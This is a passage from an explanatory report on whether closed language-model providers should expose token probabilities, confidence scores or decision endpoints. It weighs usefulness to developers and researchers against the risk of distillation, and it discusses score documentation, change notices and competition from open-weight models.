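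Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, want probabilities for a different purpose, which is to change what the model writes. Their example is a company that wants product descriptions in its own style. The developer trains a small second model on the company's texts and, at each step, multiplies the closed model's probability $b_v$ for each token by the small model's probability $r_v$:

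$$p_v=\frac{b_v\,r_v}{\sum_u b_u\,r_u}$$

If the closed model gives "shoe", "sneaker" and "trainer" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the small model gives them 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the combined probabilities are 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13. The system writes "sneaker", although the closed model gave "shoe" the highest probability.

The researchers tested this on three open models that stood in for closed ones. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, measured by BLEU, which scores the overlap with reference texts from 0 to 1:

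| Task | Model alone | With three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E NLG) | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.369 |
| Sentences from facts (Web NLG) | 0.145 | 0.203 | 0.128 | 0.254 |
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.267 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.061 |

On the Adidas texts, which are the closest to the company in the example, the combination barely beat the small model alone, by a margin within the variation between runs. The gains could also be smaller on a leading commercial model, because such models follow style instructions better than Llama 3.1 8B does.

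The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, both while the system writes and for the company's existing texts during training. An API that returned these probabilities would also help someone distill the provider's model. It would be slow too, because the developer chooses each token outside the API, so a 300-token description could take 300 requests. A provider could avoid both problems by running the small model on its own servers.

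Scientists often need the probability of words they choose themselves. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can test whether the model gives "leaves", which is unusual but possible, a higher probability than "water", which wouldn't work. Both words may fall outside the 20 most likely. Asking the model which word fits better would test its ability to answer questions about sentences instead, and a decision endpoint would have the same drawback. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that has returned probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

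Michaelov and colleagues want more than better probabilities, because outsiders can't tell whether a result comes from the language model or from a hidden prompt, filter or search tool around it. Results also go out of date. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. They therefore suggest that providers keep exact versions available and offer models without the hidden components. Until then, they advise researchers to use open-weight models where possible, though a closed model can still show that a task can be done.

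Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* makes the most modest request, for logprobs especially on open-weight models and on models behind the frontier, where theft isn't a threat. The request is hard to dispute for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and compute the probabilities.

### The providers' case for restriction

Providers have made a serious public case for limiting what outsiders can learn from their models, but it concerns text and reasoning, not probabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation threatens safety as well as its sales, because "Illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards". A copy might help someone develop a biological weapon when the original would have refused, and if the copier publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

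Anthropic also described a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed ordinary requests with ones meant to copy the model. A provider facing such a network can't simply reserve richer outputs for honest customers, because it doesn't know which customers are honest.

The risk of copying is a strong argument against returning full distributions or reasoning text. It is a weaker argument against returning a list of 5 or 20 logprobs, since no public evidence shows that such lists make copying much easier. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but withdrawing logprobs does degrade it for the developers who relied on them.

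### Comparing the options

Nobody has tested all the possible forms of access on one product, so the ratings below combine the evidence from earlier sections with judgement:

| Form of access | Usefulness to developers | What it leaks | Ease of gaming | Cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distributions | Highest: any label, steering, research | Most: helps distillation and the recovery of prompts and the final layer | Hard to tune without changing the model | About 100 MB for a 500-token answer | Developers with labelled cases, researchers |
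| Top 5 or 20 logprobs | High for short labels, low for a reasoning model's final answer | Some help for distillation; little else without logit bias | Hard to tune without changing the model | Very low | Developers with labelled cases |
| Rounded or noisy logprobs | Rounding mainly harms rare outcomes; noise harms all scores | Rounding hides little; enough noise protects the final layer | Providers can hide small changes | Very low | Developers, who need more cases if there is noise |
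| One score per answer | High for routing, if the score predicts errors well | Little, but helps a rival select training data | Providers can tune it to public tests | Provider must build and retest it | Developers with labelled cases |
| "Uncertain" flag | Moderate: depends on the provider's threshold | Least | Easy: the provider can move the threshold | Same as a score | Developers can compare error rates with and without the flag |
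| Decision endpoint | High for fixed answers, indirect for free text | Labels and grades | Providers can tune it; users can reword inputs | Cents per million tokens | Developers with labelled cases |
| Recalibration on the developer's own labels | Makes a score that ranks well usable with exact thresholds | Nothing beyond the original signal | Hard for the provider | 50 to a few hundred labels for each model | The developer |
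| Richer access for verified users | High for the few who qualify | Depends on checks and limits | Fake identities; auditors can expose tuned scores | Staff and contracts | Auditors or researchers |

For products that route doubtful answers, one score per answer offers the best balance of usefulness and leakage. The score can also draw on reasoning that the provider hides. Since June 2026, OpenAI has returned moderation scores with the generated answer when developers request them. These scores rate harmful content in the prompt and the answer. OpenAI could return an error score the same way, but it would first need a classifier that predicts errors well across its customers' varied tasks.

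A flag reveals less information than a score, and the resulting loss to a developer can be calculated. Suppose a calibrated score gives 600 answers a 0.98 chance of being right, 300 answers 0.85 and 100 answers 0.40. If each review costs 2 and each error costs 20, reviewing everything would cost 2,000. If the provider flags only answers scored below 0.50, the developer pays 200 to review 100 answers and 1,140 for the 57 errors among the rest, a total of 1,340. With the score itself, the developer would review everything below 0.90 and pay 1,040 in total.

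So the flag gives this developer about two thirds of the possible saving. A developer whose errors cost only 4 would lose nothing, because the flag's threshold of 0.50 is already the best one for that product. The provider could let developers choose from ten thresholds, but this would leak as much information as a rounded score, because it would reveal the score to within about a tenth.

Some services with a narrow purpose also still return logprobs. Microsoft documents them for OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription models as a way to understand the model's confidence. A low logprob can show an editor which word to listen to again. Transcripts also reveal little of the reasoning or coding skill that distillers want. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-4o transcription models in February 2027, so developers who use these scores need to check whether the replacements return them.

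### Does verified access include probabilities?

OpenAI has several programs that give approved customers more access than the public. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a digest of company announcements, its Trusted Access for Cyber program had three tiers in May: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks on a customer's own systems. In August, OpenAI offered two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and required separate approval for models trained specially for security work. Approved life science organizations can use its Rosalind models.

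These schemes change which model a customer can use or which requests it will fulfil. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention probabilities in its descriptions of them. An Anthropic programme gives verified scientists free or cheaper access to Claude, but its announcement doesn't list probabilities among the benefits.

OpenAI may already be able to grant logprobs to selected customers. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted the error message "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model". The wording suggests that OpenAI could permit these requests from some accounts, but every account might get the same refusal.

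Verified access would suit audits because they need few answers. By the bound given earlier, about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect a score that is 0.05 too high. The smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February collected more than 150,000 exchanges. A limit of 10,000 scored answers per organization would therefore allow a useful audit while giving a distiller very little data.

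With a limit of 10,000 answers per account, 20,000 fraudulent accounts could still collect 200 million answers, so the provider would have to verify organizations, not just accounts. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Stricter checks could exclude independent researchers and small companies. The limited access also wouldn't help a product that needs a score for every answer.

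An auditor's access helps others only if they can understand the results. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FACETS* that logprobs are meaningful to an engineer but not to a compliance officer who has to certify that a model doesn't invent medical claims. They built a browser tool that displays logprobs without any programming. But in the medical experiment described earlier, shading uncertain words made people agree with the model more often without improving their answers. A compliance officer would probably learn more from a table showing how many answers were wrong at each score.

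### What should come with a score

In *On Model Control & Metadata*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether Apple would provide logprobs or confidence scores. An Apple engineer replied with instructions for running standard benchmarks. A benchmark can show that a model gets 90% of exam questions right, but not which of today's answers to review. Confidence scores can help a developer choose which answers to review, but the developer still needs test results to know how often answers scored 0.80 are right.

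Documentation should start with what the score predicts, because the same 0.80 could be the probability of the next token, the chance that the answer is correct, or the chance that a supplied document supports it. It should also list the cases in which the score is missing. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* found by experiment that logprobs disappeared when the answer had to follow a template.

Providers should also disclose any changes they make to the numbers. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* described OpenAI's logprobs as "quantized" and error-prone, and another in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believed that OpenAI hid the true values of chosen tokens outside the top 20. Neither gave proof. If the second claim were true, users would lose the values for the least likely chosen tokens, which are especially useful for finding errors.

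Providers need to report test results separately for each task and language, because an average can hide a serious problem. For example, suppose 1,000 answers are each scored 0.90, with 900 in English and 100 in Welsh. If 92% of the English answers and 72% of the Welsh ones are right, overall accuracy is exactly 90% and the score looks perfectly calibrated. But Welsh users would face almost three times the 10% error rate that the score implies. Providers should also give the number of cases, since with only 100 Welsh answers, the true accuracy for Welsh could be about nine percentage points higher or lower.

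Finally, developers need notice of changes. OpenAI set a good example in September 2026, when it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It named the models and recommended that developers who use images rerun their tests. But a public announcement may not reach everyone. Chauvin describes a case in which the hosting company Together AI announced that it would redirect requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. A developer who missed the announcement would have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed. Including the exact model version with every score would make the change visible.

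The version also matters when a provider switches models for a single request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that could degrade answers to requests flagged as suspected distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologized and would visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A threshold tested on Fable 5 wouldn't be valid for those answers, so the developer has to know which model produced them. Three months later, the US agencies recommended altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. A provider that followed this advice could not also promise to disclose every change that affects its scores.

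Developers can partly check such promises even without logprobs. Chauvin describes a newer method that sends thousands of short prompts to find some where the model's first token varies between identical requests. On those prompts, a small change to the model shifts how often each token appears. The method costs more than tracking logprobs but works on almost any API.

### Competition from open-weight models

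Developers who run an open-weight model can use every option in the table except a score that someone else has built and tested. They don't necessarily need their own hardware. Michaelov and colleagues note that Hugging Face's hosting service returns logprobs, and that two publicly accessible research services, NDIF in the United States and eDIF in Europe, let scientists read the hidden states of widely used open-weight models. A researcher could train an internal probe on these research services for free.

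Rosenblat warns that closed providers could lose developers to these models, and attributes much of the success of DeepSeek's R1, which topped US app stores, to its openness. The app rankings are weak evidence for this warning, because people who download a chat app don't see logprobs. A developer's costs support it better. For example, a closed model without scores might be right 95% of the time, and an open model only 92%, but reviewing the 15% of the open model's answers with the lowest scores might catch 70% of its errors. With the same costs as before, using the closed model without review would cost 1.00 per answer. The open model would cost 0.78, with 0.30 for reviews and 0.48 for the remaining errors.

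The weaker, open model is the better choice here, but the closed model would cost only 0.60 if it were right 97% of the time. A good score can make up for only a small difference in accuracy. The developer could also narrow the open model's advantage by using stated confidence or resampling with the closed model.

So far, open-weight models have not led OpenAI or Google to restore logprobs on their strongest models. Developers who asked for logprobs on GPT-5 in 2025 still can't get them from GPT-6 Astra. Competition from TypeSafe's Jev, which sold probabilities, may have had more effect. OpenAI and Google both released decision endpoints within about two months of Jev's release, though they may have started work earlier.
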